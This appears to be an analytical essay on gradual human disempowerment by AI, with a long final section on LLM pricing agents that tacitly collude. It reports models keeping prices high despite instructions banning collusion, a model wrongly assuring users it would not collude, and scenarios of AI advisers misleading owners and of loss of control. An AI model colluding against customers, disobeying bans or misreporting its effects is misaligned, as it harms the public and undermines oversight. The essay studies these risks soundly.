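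Critch then changes the details, but the ending is always the same. In a second version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In a third, regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries have to follow or decline in importance. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which carries on if one person wanders off, no matter who is in front. Competition similarly keeps automation going whichever company or country takes the next step. He concludes that aligning or shutting down one company's AI wouldn't be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

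Critch wrote all the versions, so their shared ending is not evidence that the process is as robust as he thinks. Some of the harm may also come from misaligned agents, because training gave his companies opaque real objectives that only loosely amount to "maximising production".

Critch credits the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander with the idea of an economy that runs without people. Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, and its chief executive wants a yacht. The company replaces each of them with software or robots because this is profitable, and an automated fund buys the shares. Eventually the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies, and the trade serves no purpose beyond creating more business.

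To show that such an economy could sustain itself, Alexander imagined one company that uses mining robots to produce steel and another that uses steel to make mining robots. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so both can grow without human customers.

He then raised a serious doubt about his own idea. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to companies that sell to people, and so on, so nobody has a reason to finance a loop that serves no one. People should also be the ultimate owners, however many funds own one another's shares. He thought a closed economy might still arise by accident, for instance if each of a hundred layers of suppliers slightly misjudged what its customers wanted. As an invented example, if each layer preserved 99% of the purpose passed to it, the hundredth would preserve about 37%. But errors don't always accumulate, because a customer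 who gets the wrong steel can send it back. Alexander didn't expect the future to look like his story, mainly because he thought superintelligent AI would transform the world before such an economy could develop.

### Getting what people can measure

Errors are more likely to accumulate if they all point the same way, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a reason why they might in *What failure looks like* (2019). He observes that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A police force can find out by experiment what reduces the number of reported crimes, but it is much harder to learn what prevents crime, since some things that reduce reports only discourage people from making them. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so he expects it to widen the gap between what is easy to measure and what people care about.

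For a time, people would notice such failures and choose better measures. Christiano thinks this work would eventually become too complicated for people to do unaided, and they would hand it to AI systems that were themselves pursuing something measurable. Investors might own more and more on paper while their advisers misled them about what their money was achieving. Some countries might slow down, but they would fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile, people would really get richer for a while, and informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong.

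This is very close to relative disempowerment, but Christiano was describing what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its operators want. Kulveit and colleagues think the drift can occur even if each AI system follows its instructions. The two positions overlap in practice, because an AI system can follow its instructions without doing what its operators intended. If officials tell a system to reduce complaints about the police and it makes complaining harder, people could reasonably disagree about whether to call it misaligned.

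The gradual stage may also be short. In the comments on the post, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that halfway situations are unstable. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to improve alignment and undo the manipulation, and people who had lost that ability to soon lose control altogether. Christiano agreed that the period he had described could be quite brief.

### A worked example

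People can lose their economic weight while they get richer. The following example illustrates this with invented growth rates and is not a forecast. An economy starts with 100 units of yearly spending, adjusted for inflation. Of this, 95 units go on things for people and grow by 2% a year. The other 5 are machine reinvestment, in which automated companies buy equipment and computing from one another to expand, and this grows by 20% a year.

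| Year | Spending for people | Machine reinvestment | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 116 | 31 | 79% |
| 18 | 136 | 133 | 50% |
| 30 | 172 | 1,187 | 13% |

The two are equal when 95 × 1.02^t = 5 × 1.20^t, where t is the number of years. Dividing both sides by 5 and by 1.02^t gives 19 = (1.20 ÷ 1.02)^t, so t = log 19 ÷ log(1.20 ÷ 1.02), or about 18.1 years. By then spending for people has risen 43%, to 136, and people would have seen no sign of the change in their own budgets.

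The example can also show how relative disempowerment might become absolute disempowerment. Suppose both groups need electricity, the supply is fixed at 100 units, and each group spends the same fraction of its money on it. People get 95 units at the start. After 18 years they spend 43% more but get only about 50 units, because the price has risen by more than 43%. If the fixed resource were farmland, people could be much richer in most things but short of food.

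A lasting gap between the growth rates matters far more than the starting point. If machine reinvestment began at 1 unit instead of 5, it would still catch up in about 28 years. If it began at 5 units but grew by only 5% a year, catching up would take about a century. If it grew by 20% a year for ten years and then slowed to 2%, people's share would stop falling at 79%. Supporters of the argument need evidence that rapid growth would continue for decades, but most booms end much sooner.

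The example also leaves out taxation. A levy of 15% a year on machine reinvestment, spent on people, would reduce its growth to 2%, because 1.20 × 0.85 = 1.02, and the machine share would stay at about 5%. This assumes that a government could collect the levy every year from companies that would rather not pay, without losing them to countries with lower taxes. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a government could do this without international cooperation.

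The example also leaves out any outside limit on growth. After fifty years of growth at 20%, machine reinvestment would be about 9,100 times its original size, and it would probably run short of energy, materials or sites long before then. Such a limit would slow the machines, but it wouldn't necessarily protect people. As the electricity example shows, people might be outbid before the growth stopped.

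The least obvious assumption is in the labels. Every economy spends part of its income on equipment, normally to produce more for people later. If people own the automated companies and can draw on their output whenever they like, by year 30 they are enormously rich and have only postponed enjoying their wealth. Alexander raised the same doubt. Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that owning capital doesn't preserve power when technology changes quickly. His example is the English landed aristocracy, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But those entrepreneurs were also people, so the example shows that one group of owners can displace another. It leaves open whether people in general could lose their claim on what machines produce.

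Dafoe's mechanism suggests how ownership might fail to keep people in control. Suppose two groups each own half of the automated companies. One group reinvests everything, and its companies grow by 20% a year. The other takes out a twelfth of its money each year to spend on itself, which reduces growth to 10%. After twenty years the second group owns only about 15% of the total, so most of the economy belongs to those who take nothing out. Yet the second group's holdings have grown almost sevenfold, and the first group could start spending at any time. To show that people had lost control, supporters of this view would need evidence that the first group couldn't stop reinvesting, or that its members would lose so much by stopping that almost none would.

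## The view that people drive the momentum and can stop it

Some writers argue that "the system" is a name for particular people who make choices and often profit from them, and that other people have resisted those choices before and can do so again. These writers disagree with Winner's theory and the gradual-disempowerment argument, which both imply that replacing the people in charge of a large system would do little to change its course.

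### The councils that kept out the grid

Hughes disagreed with people who called technology a juggernaut. His main counterexample, in an interview with American Heritage, was Britain. He said that the British valued local government highly, that large networks did not suit a patchwork of small authorities, and that for many years the British protected the authorities by rejecting the networks. He called this "a nice example of a culture defending itself". The interviewer put it more strongly, writing that small-town councils had completely stopped electrification for many years.

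Hughes thought that when a technology arrives from elsewhere, people can either adapt it to their way of life or change how they live to suit it. In the 1950s, a political decision to tax cars by engine size helped to shape the cars Europeans drove. Because of this tax and expensive petrol, they drove small cars, while Americans, who had cheap petrol and no such tax, drove large ones.

The British example is better evidence that people can delay a large system than that they can stop one. As Dafoe pointed out, Britain's small electricity companies eventually gave way to larger systems. The councils also acted early, when few jobs, loans or homes depended on a regional grid. Removing a grid that already lit their streets might have been much harder.

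### Feedback that slows a process down

The most detailed recent criticism of gradual disempowerment is *Why do we need social singularity?* by Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences. Jedlička criticises two accounts, one by Kulveit and colleagues and the other a 2025 scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms from AI slowly add up until society collapses.

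Jedlička's main complaint is that both accounts contain only positive feedback, which strengthens a change, as when a company automates, makes more money and spends some of it lobbying for more automation. They leave out negative feedback, which weakens a change. For example, people who lose their jobs to AI may strike or vote for restrictions, which would slow automation down. A forecast that leaves out such reactions will exaggerate how far automation goes.

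This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss corrections such as taxing AI companies and explain how these could fail. But they say much less about how people would organise, find allies and fight one another, and Jedlička thinks the future could depend on this.

He first argues that people act on their interpretation of events, whether or not it is right. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, if the public blames AI for job losses that bad management caused, the anger is still real and politicians still have to respond to it.

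Beliefs matter more once people organise around them. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters struck in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI, and the contract that ended the strike restricted how studios could use it. Jedlička points out that many of the workers whose jobs AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise.

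He also expects AI to create its own defenders. People whose income depends on AI, such as employees of AI companies and their suppliers, would have reason to support its expansion, much as electrical engineers supported EBASCO in the 1920s. Some people may become attached to AI companions and take their side, while others may resent systems that seem to manage them. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists" facing "anti-AI radicals". Hughes's account of momentum already includes the first group, and Jedlička adds the second.

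### Railway gauges and political regimes

Jedlička also argues that political decisions can determine how a whole industry develops. British railway companies had fought a "gauge war" over how far apart the rails should be, and Parliament settled it with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make the British gauge standard there too.

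Only the British case shows people deliberately steering a technology. The American gauge was largely a by-product of a war. Both cases also ended in lock-in, as Jedlička accepts. Legislators could choose a gauge in 1846, but each mile of track laid afterwards made it more expensive for their successors to change it.

Different countries may make different choices about AI. Jedlička suggests that the European Union, with its stronger social security and workers' rights, may absorb job losses with less conflict than the United States. The Chinese Communist Party can control the use of AI and what people say about it. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be global and permanent. Supporters of Dafoe's argument would reply that countries that limit their use of AI fall behind those that don't, so the differences may not last.

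If the Party directs how AI develops in China, identifiable people are driving it, but ordinary citizens still may not be able to stop it.

### When people react before the machines arrive

The "social singularity" in Jedlička's title plays on the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI advances so far that it transforms society. A social singularity is a sudden change in society caused by people expecting that point to be near. The reaction has to be strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI, and ordinary protests and slow regulation don't count.

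Suppose most office workers become convinced that AI will replace them within five years. They hold a general strike, and the government bans companies from using AI to run whole departments. The workers may have been right about what AI could do, but the replacement never happens, because they acted on the prediction.

People can also speed up a technology by expecting it. In Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary describes Albert Einstein's August 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible. The letter helped start the Manhattan Project, which aimed to build the bomb before Germany could, though Germany never made a sustained effort to build one.

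Jedlička accepts that a government might crush a revolt and delay change for decades. He also says that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts them. This makes his view hard to test, because a supporter can always respond to a calm decade by saying that the revolt is still to come. He gives good reasons to expect more conflict than Kulveit and colleagues describe, but no way to estimate how likely the resisters are to win.

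### The companies behind the momentum

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, is more specific about who drives AI forward. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* listed the main companies in the market as Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Not all of these were independent, since Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic.

The institute traces this concentration to about 2012, when it became clear that existing algorithms worked much better with more data and computing power. The largest technology companies already had plenty of both and quickly hired the people who knew how to use them, so they benefited from the idea that bigger AI is better. Start-ups have to use these companies' computing power and routes to customers, and the companies that own data centres can profit from the building boom even if AI disappoints.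 On this account, the push for bigger AI is largely a business strategy, though it looks like the natural direction of the technology.

The institute thinks talk of inevitability is part of the companies' strategy. If people believe that human-level AI is coming whatever they do, or that China will build it first, they are more likely to accept subsidies and less likely to insist on regulation. Winner described organisations that use a crisis to justify their growth. The institute describes the same behaviour but blames the companies, and it wants governments and workers to challenge them.

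The report's claim that AI had no profitable uses, and none in sight, is no longer true. This weakens the suggestion that the boom might collapse by itself but strengthens the argument about power, since profitable companies have more to spend on influence.

The report's evidence shows that a few companies gain from AI's growth, but not that the growth would stop without them. Other companies under the same competitive pressure might take their place, as in Critch's stories. To show otherwise, the institute would need an example of an AI developer with different owners, perhaps a public one, that faced similar rivals and chose to grow more slowly. The institute does point out that American courts found Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising. Those rulings show that governments can still challenge such companies, though a finding of monopoly changes little until a court orders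 a remedy.

### Whether a strike would still work

The AI Now Institute calls organising workers the "clearest path" to protecting people from AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that resistance has worked partly because employers and governments needed people, and AI may change that.

A strike could lose much of its leverage if software can do most of the strikers' work. Suppose a strike costs a company $10 million a week, and meeting the workers' demands would cost it $100 million in total. The company saves money by giving in if it expects the strike to last more than ten weeks. If software can do 80% of the strikers' work, the strike costs only $2 million a week, and giving in saves money only if the strike would last more than fifty weeks, which is longer than most workers can go without pay.

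The Luddites and the screenwriters seem to fit this argument. Machines were already taking over the Luddites' work, and Jedlička admits that machine-breaking often had only short-lived direct effects. The studios still needed people to write scripts, and the writers won restrictions on AI. But trade unions were illegal in Britain in 1811 and legal in the United States in 2023, so the law may explain the different outcomes as well as leverage does.

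A revolt faces a similar problem, because machines might not refuse to fire on a crowd. Jedlička says Kulveit and colleagues assume that security forces with AI would stop a revolt. He objects that this assumption treats people as onlookers, but he doesn't explain how a revolt would succeed against such forces.

His idea of a social singularity suggests a better answer, although he doesn't use it this way. If people react to AI before it can replace them, they can still strike, withhold taxes or refuse orders. The screenwriters went on strike while studios still needed them. This approach depends on enough people acting in time. Gradual change makes that harder, because there may be no single event to alert them, and those who gain first will tell everyone else not to worry.

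People can also have power without being needed as workers. British councils could keep out electricity networks because they had legal authority, even though no power company depended on the councillors' labour. Opponents of nuclear power, most of whom never worked in the industry, have held it back in many countries. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that laws and votes matter only while the state depends on its citizens. They may be right, but that is a claim about why governments obey the law, and we can't settle it by looking at the history of strikes.

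### Slow adoption

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic than the AI Now Institute. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that AI will change the economy over decades, which gives people time to keep it under control. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect the effects to be very large. They reject the idea that technology determines its own future.

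Their argument depends on the difference between what AI can do and what people use it for. Companies have to turn an invention into products, people have to start using them, and organisations have to change how they work. Electricity did little for factory productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. The larger gains came only when owners redesigned their factories around it, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and organised workers.

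Concerns about safety also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier looked at about fifty kinds of software that predict people's behaviour or outcomes in areas such as insurance and criminal justice. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complicated models can fail in ways that testers miss. One tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had made.

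Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control by auditing AI, monitoring it and building in automatic cut-offs. For example, after automated trading contributed to a sudden stock-market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which pause trading. They also think that more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI, and that competition needn't prevent such supervision if regulators penalise companies for unsafe behaviour. Their example is the self-driving car company Cruise, which was more aggressive than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

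These are good reasons to doubt that AI will suddenly take over the economy, but Kulveit and colleagues do not predict that it will. Slow adoption helps people keep control only if they use the time, and it may even help a system gain momentum. During the decades when manufacturers were learning to use electricity, utilities acquired the debts, engineers and political allies that made them hard to redirect.

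Narayanan and Kapoor also concede to the other side that if a person has to approve every AI decision, the person will either start approving them without real scrutiny or lose out to a less safe competitor. They believe monitoring can work where individual approval can't. But companies that save money by cutting approval may also save money by cutting monitoring, unless regulators stop them.

Social media is the exception that should worry them most. They acknowledge that market forces failed to make the companies serve the public and that regulators acted slowly, partly because it is hard to prove that an algorithm caused a particular harm. A gradual loss of human influence would resemble social media more than a car crash. Their analysis also leaves out military AI, where Kulveit and colleagues think competition will be strongest.

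### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

Narayanan and Kapoor had said that their argument would hold however fast AI advanced, so its rapid improvement in 2026 doesn't refute them. Rapid adoption of AI for important decisions would weaken their argument much more, and they named this as a key thing to watch.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, keeps the same main view but gives more attention to what could go wrong. It points out that criminals don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before misusing it. It still prefers strengthening society's defences to restricting what AI companies can release, but admits that this requires competent, ordinary policymaking, which the United States is not good at. This is a serious problem for an argument that relies on institutions using the time they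 have.

In a July talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. He thought that the slowest stage, in which organisations reorganise around AI, had not really begun even in software engineering. He also reported that the accuracy of leading AI agents had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time is much more useful if people can predict which tasks it will fail.

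He then came close to agreeing with Kulveit and colleagues. He said a future in which AI owns and runs companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian, even if the AI were aligned. But he disagrees that it is inevitable, and thinks policy and politics can prevent it with a lot of work. New AI laws and opposition to data centres in 2026 show that some people have started this work.

By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were arguing in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that institutions need "serious reforms" to keep serving their purpose. They also criticised people who want to preserve existing institutions exactly as they are. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but their optimism now depends less on institutions having time and more on people reforming them.

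### Facts and descriptions

Some of this disagreement is about facts. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that it depends on whether AI will be able to do everything a person can do, and do it better. That matters a great deal for jobs, but it doesn't determine who will be in control. A country could have AI capable of running its power grid and still require people to run it. That leaves open whether the country could sustain this requirement while its rivals automated, and whether a government that didn't need its citizens' work would still enforce it.

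Other parts of the disagreement are about which description is more useful. Suppose a utility's directors approve a new power station because they need the income to repay its bonds. Two historians might agree about what happened, but one attributes the decision to the debt and the other to the directors. Naming the directors is more useful to a court deciding who is responsible, while someone predicting what the next directors will do learns more from the debt. Winner never denied that people make the decisions, so his critics can't refute him just by pointing to the people. They need cases in which different people, with the same debts and competitors, decided differently and kept their positions.

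Zachary complains in Technology and Society that American politicians, including Senator Bernie Sanders, talk about AI as a force that arrives from outside society, although most scholars think that society shapes technology. If voters believe that nobody can stop AI, fewer of them will try. But Zachary also quotes Winner's complaint that the scholars' theories are useful for studying past choices but "distinctly impotent" on present ones. Telling people that they have a choice doesn't help much unless someone can also tell them who has the authority to act and what they would have to give up.

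Even the claim that people can stop a system is unclear. If most citizens of a democracy wanted to close a particular data centre today, they might fail, because its owner has legal rights. A large and determined majority could probably change the law, but that might take years. This kind of control was already slow and partial before AI. To show that AI is taking it away, Kulveit and colleagues would need evidence that equally large majorities find it harder to get their way than they used to.

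## The view that AI which does as it is told would keep systems on course

People who resisted large systems in the past had little help from machines. AI that reliably did what people asked might make resistance easier. They could ask it whether a power grid or an economy was drifting away from what they wanted, then tell it to help them correct the drift. On this view, humanity could lose control completely only if the AI were misaligned.

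*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, makes this case in detail. The author agrees that competition and the loss of human jobs could leave very few people with power, but doubts that the people who own the machines and run the governments would lose it too.

### The case for faithful AI

On this view, if software does all the work, nobody earns wages and all income goes to the people who own the machines. A faithful AI would invest on their behalf. Even if the law let AI systems earn wages, companies could add more of them so cheaply that competition would push those wages down to about the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than half and give the money to people. In stories such as Critch's production web, it therefore isn't clear why shareholders would end up with nothing if each company's AI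 served them.

The author makes a similar argument about culture. AI may come to produce most of what people read and watch, but people will decide what sells as long as they have the money. Some products, such as TikTok, already exploit psychological weaknesses. The author expects people harmed by such products to do visibly badly, and others to copy those who are flourishing. This would work best where the harm appears quickly. It would work less well for smoking, because most smokers seem fine for years.

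The notes are most persuasive about the people at the top. Kulveit and colleagues would have to explain how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading AI companies could all lose power while each had an honest and extremely capable adviser. These people would want such advice, and it would warn them before they lost control. There are perhaps a few dozen of them, few enough to negotiate. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because anyone who breaks an agreement can expect retaliation.

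Ordinary citizens could have AI that represents their political interests. It might read a thousand-page planning application, explain how the project would affect their street, and file an objection. People can give decisions to such an AI without losing control, just as someone who hires a good accountant usually ends up with more control over their money. The author thinks that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could even be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent.

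Gradual change would also give people time to understand the problem and use AI to solve it. Like Shulman, the author doubts that slight misalignment would last, because people could use the AI to work on alignment. In the notes, the author doesn't rule out everyone losing power to aligned AI, but guesses, after only a couple of days of thinking about the paper, that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

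### Who asks, and who can act

A warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Suppose a utility plans to build power stations that households may never need but will spend thirty years paying for. An engineer's AI points this out, but the engineer can't cancel the project. The directors' AI gives them the same forecast and adds that the company's profits depend on building. The regulator's AI finds that the plan meets every rule, and the regulator has no power to reject it on other grounds. The utility builds the power stations even though all three AIs were honest and competent.

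An AI that obeys the law would also refuse to help with some of the methods people have used to change unresponsive institutions. For example, it would presumably have refused to help the Luddites destroy textile machinery.

People may also believe a warning and still have good reason to ignore it. A board that reviews every contract its AI proposes may lose business to a rival that doesn't. Each board's AI may advise that both companies would be better off if neither rushed, but the careful board can't slow its rival down alone. It needs an agreement with the rival, which competition law might forbid, or a rule that applies to both.

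Supporters of faithful AI have a good answer to this. The board can keep control without reviewing every contract, as long as it keeps the right to decide what happens to the profits, and that may cost very little. In the earlier example of two groups of owners, the group that spent half of its gains was left with only 15% of the automated companies after twenty years. If it spent 5% of its gains on people instead, it would grow by 19% a year rather than 20%, and would still own about 46% of the companies after twenty years and 40% after fifty.

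Competition therefore removes people's influence quickly only if looking after them takes a large share of what companies could otherwise reinvest. Looking after people probably wouldn't take that much in a very rich economy, but it might during the transition, when homes and farms would compete with data centres for land and electricity.

Even if this view is right, most people may not find it comforting. In the worst case in the notes, leaders shelter in bunkers or have their brains scanned during fierce economic or military competition, then later take control of the resources their AI has won. That wouldn't help anyone outside the bunkers, but it is consistent with the argument, which requires only that some people stay in charge.

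It is also uncertain whether better advisers would make rivals more likely to cooperate. AI diplomats might find compromises that people miss. But they might also be better at making threats and commitments that nobody can take back. A weaker country might reject a fair deal because it couldn't tell whether the deal was a trap.

The case for faithful AI also assumes that people want honest advice. The notes' author, trying to make the best argument for the other side, imagines about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones that adapt AI for particular customers. Most people choose AI that flatters them and plays down bad news about the future. A minority insists on truthful AI, but its members are less keen to use AI or start AI companies, so they own less and less of the economy. The author found this story more convincing than expected, though it relies on AI that is somewhat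 misaligned. How misaligned is debatable, because an AI that spares its user bad news may be following the user's wishes exactly, even if the user later regrets them.

### Loyalty to an owner

People on both sides of this debate accept that faithful AI could leave a few owners with most of the power. A utility's faithful AI will try to get a good price for the utility's electricity, and the customers will pay that price. The customers could have faithful AI too, but it could use only the bargaining power they already have. It could switch them to a cheaper supplier if there were one, but if every supplier charged the same high price, it might be able to do little more than tell them so.

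Economists can test this problem on a small scale with pricing software. They can give each seller in a market a program designed to earn as much as possible for its owner, then see whether customers get a result they would reject.

### How prices stay high without an agreement

Members of a cartel agree to keep their prices high. Sellers can sometimes keep prices high without an explicit agreement, by watching and responding to one another's prices. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) found that simple learning programs could do this in a simulated market with two sellers. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, and Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, describe that experiment and reuse its market.

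Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning programs, which start with no information about the market. Each program tries different prices, keeps a running estimate of how much profit each price brings in each situation, and increasingly chooses the prices with the best estimates. The two programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They still learned to charge more than competing sellers normally would. When one cut its price, the other responded with low prices too, and both then gradually returned to the higher price.

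In this market the sellers offer slightly different products, each costing 1 to make. A product priced at p gets a score of e^((2 − p) ÷ 0.25). The seller's share of customers is this score divided by 1 plus the sum of all the sellers' scores. The 1 represents the choice to buy nothing.

The two benchmarks are the competitive price, at which no seller can earn more by changing its own price alone, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of all the sellers would charge. The table gives the figures for Lee's version of the market, which has four sellers. The last row follows from the same formula and uses a standard measure of how much customers gain from the market, which here is 0.25 times the natural logarithm of the total.

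| | Competitive price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| Profit per seller | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Customers who buy nothing | 2% | 24% |
| Benefit to customers | 1.02 | 0.36 |

Suppose all four sellers charge the monopoly price and one of them cuts its price to 1.50. It takes many of the others' customers, and its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34. If the others then drop to the competitive price and the first seller follows, each earns 0.08 instead of 0.20. The first seller gained 0.14 from its price cut, but it loses 0.12 in each period of low prices. After two such periods, it is worse off than if it had never cut its price.

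A seller that cares about long-run profit and expects this response will therefore keep its price high. The others can reason the same way, so no one has to make a promise or send a message. Repeated dealings would help world leaders keep an agreement for the same reason, but here the customers pay for an arrangement they have no part in.

The customers also lose more than the sellers gain. Moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price costs customers 0.66 and brings the four sellers 0.48 in total. The other 0.18 is lost because some people who would have bought at the lower price now go without.

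Economists disagree about what the Q-learning results mean. Lee reports that some have shown that programs can appear to collude merely because they stop trying other prices too soon. Asker and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the program's design, especially on whether it also learns from what it would have earned at other prices. If high prices are a mistake of this kind, better programs might compete harder, and the problem would shrink as AI improved.

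### Petrol stations in Germany

There is also evidence from real markets. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, including pairs that were each other's only local competition. In Lee's summary, profit margins rose after both stations in a pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

If the software merely helped a station cut costs or predict demand, a station that adopted it alone should have benefited too. Margins rose only when both stations had it, as one would expect if the programs were responding to each other. But station owners chose when to adopt the software, so this was not a controlled experiment, and higher margins alone don't show how the programs set their prices.

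Prices can also rise when only some sellers have better software. Lee cites Brown and MacKay, who found that all sellers charge more if some can change prices faster than others. A slow seller has little to gain from a price cut that a faster rival can match almost at once.

### Language models that set prices

Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, and competitors can easily exploit it. Language models come already trained, and companies including the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic have begun to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

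Two copies of the model set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. Each could see prices from the last 100 periods and its own firm's sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers asked each copy to maximise long-run profit. They didn't tell it how demand worked or that its competitor was also a machine, and said nothing about cooperating or avoiding price wars.

They ran the simulation 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set repeated that the model should aim for profit, while the other mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher under the first set, and the two firms' combined profits came close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper could easily write either version without realising that the wording would affect what customers paid.

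Fish and colleagues then looked for the cause. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the models' plans mentioned price wars, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. Because a model's stated reasons may have little to do with its choices, the researchers tested them. They returned to earlier points in the simulations, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. The model then set higher prices, by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by a similar amount. These effects are small, so avoiding price wars probably explains only part of the result.

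According to the August 2026 version of the paper, the findings also hold for GPT-5.2, so using a much more capable model did not solve the problem.

Language models can also limit competition without setting prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models ran two firms that each chose how much of two products to make. Each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. According to Lee, each model withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply. This is efficient production, but it leaves customers with one seller for each product.

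### Whether the models were misaligned

Supporters of faithful AI could reply that these models weren't doing what their users wanted, since an honest shopkeeper may want high profits but not a cartel. In 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether using it to help set their prices would lead them to collude with other sellers, and it answered that it would not. A cautious shopkeeper might ask the same question, accept the answer, and still end up charging collusive prices.

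In the pricing experiments, however, the models did what the researchers had asked and made a profit. Their conduct might also be legal, because a violation of competition law generally requires an agreement, and a seller that only reacts to its rivals' prices may not have made one. Calling such a model misaligned implies that it should sometimes put its user's customers before its user. Many people would like AI to do that, but it goes beyond doing as it is told.

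The models are harder to defend when someone has told them not to collude. Lee describes a 2026 study in which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested two remedies on models from OpenAI, xAI and Google. Adding a ban to the models' instructions did not reduce collusion, but an enforcement mechanism outside the models did. A model that colludes despite a ban is not following its instructions, so this result doesn't count against the view that faithful AI would keep systems on course. But it suggests that people can't yet rely on instructions alone.

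### Different models in one market

In most of these experiments, every seller used the same model, and copies of one model may predict each other easily. Lee tested sellers using different models in the four-seller market. He used the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with their reasoning switched off or set as low as possible, and ran each of eleven combinations 20 times for 200 periods.

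Lee measured what share of the extra profit available to a monopolist the sellers captured. The four sellers captured 79% when they all used Anthropic's Claude, 72% with Google's Gemini, and 24% with DeepSeek's model.

Four sellers with OpenAI's GPT captured none because, instead of competing, they kept raising their prices past the monopoly level until they lost so many customers that the increases gained them nothing. Neither customers nor owners would have wanted this result, although every program had instructions to make money for its owner. Most likely, the model was bad at the job because it was very cheap and had been told to do almost no reasoning. Badly run infrastructure could likewise fail everyone without benefiting anyone or anything.

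Mixing the models didn't reliably help customers. On average, mixed markets were about as collusive as those with a single model, although the market with one of each model was significantly less so. Adding Gemini tended to make things worse for customers, because it started with the highest prices. Gemini didn't profit much from this, because Claude and DeepSeek charged a few cents less and took more of the profit, and Gemini usually let them. A law that punished whichever seller raised prices first would therefore miss the sellers that gained most.

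Replacing one model with another can thus make a large difference to customers, which supports the idea that the design of individual AI systems matters. But the sellers choose the models, and they have little reason to choose one that earns them less. Customers would need a regulator, or a new competitor that would gain from lower prices, to make the choice for them.

### Whether people could bring the prices down

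Enforcement worked in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, which gives some reason for optimism. Governments are paying attention too. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Prosecutors may still struggle when no one made an agreement and the companies didn't know what their software was doing.

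Fish and colleagues also mention a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models could communicate and used their messages to collude. Cases like this would be easier for a court, because the messages would be much closer to an ordinary price-fixing agreement.

The simulated markets also lacked several things that protect customers. No new firm could enter and offer a lower price, and the customers had no AI of their own. A thousand households with AI might combine their orders and offer them to whichever seller cut its price. One very large order can make a price cut worthwhile even if the other sellers retaliate. The experiments don't show how often that would work, so they are a fair test of AI that serves sellers but not of a market where everyone has a faithful AI.

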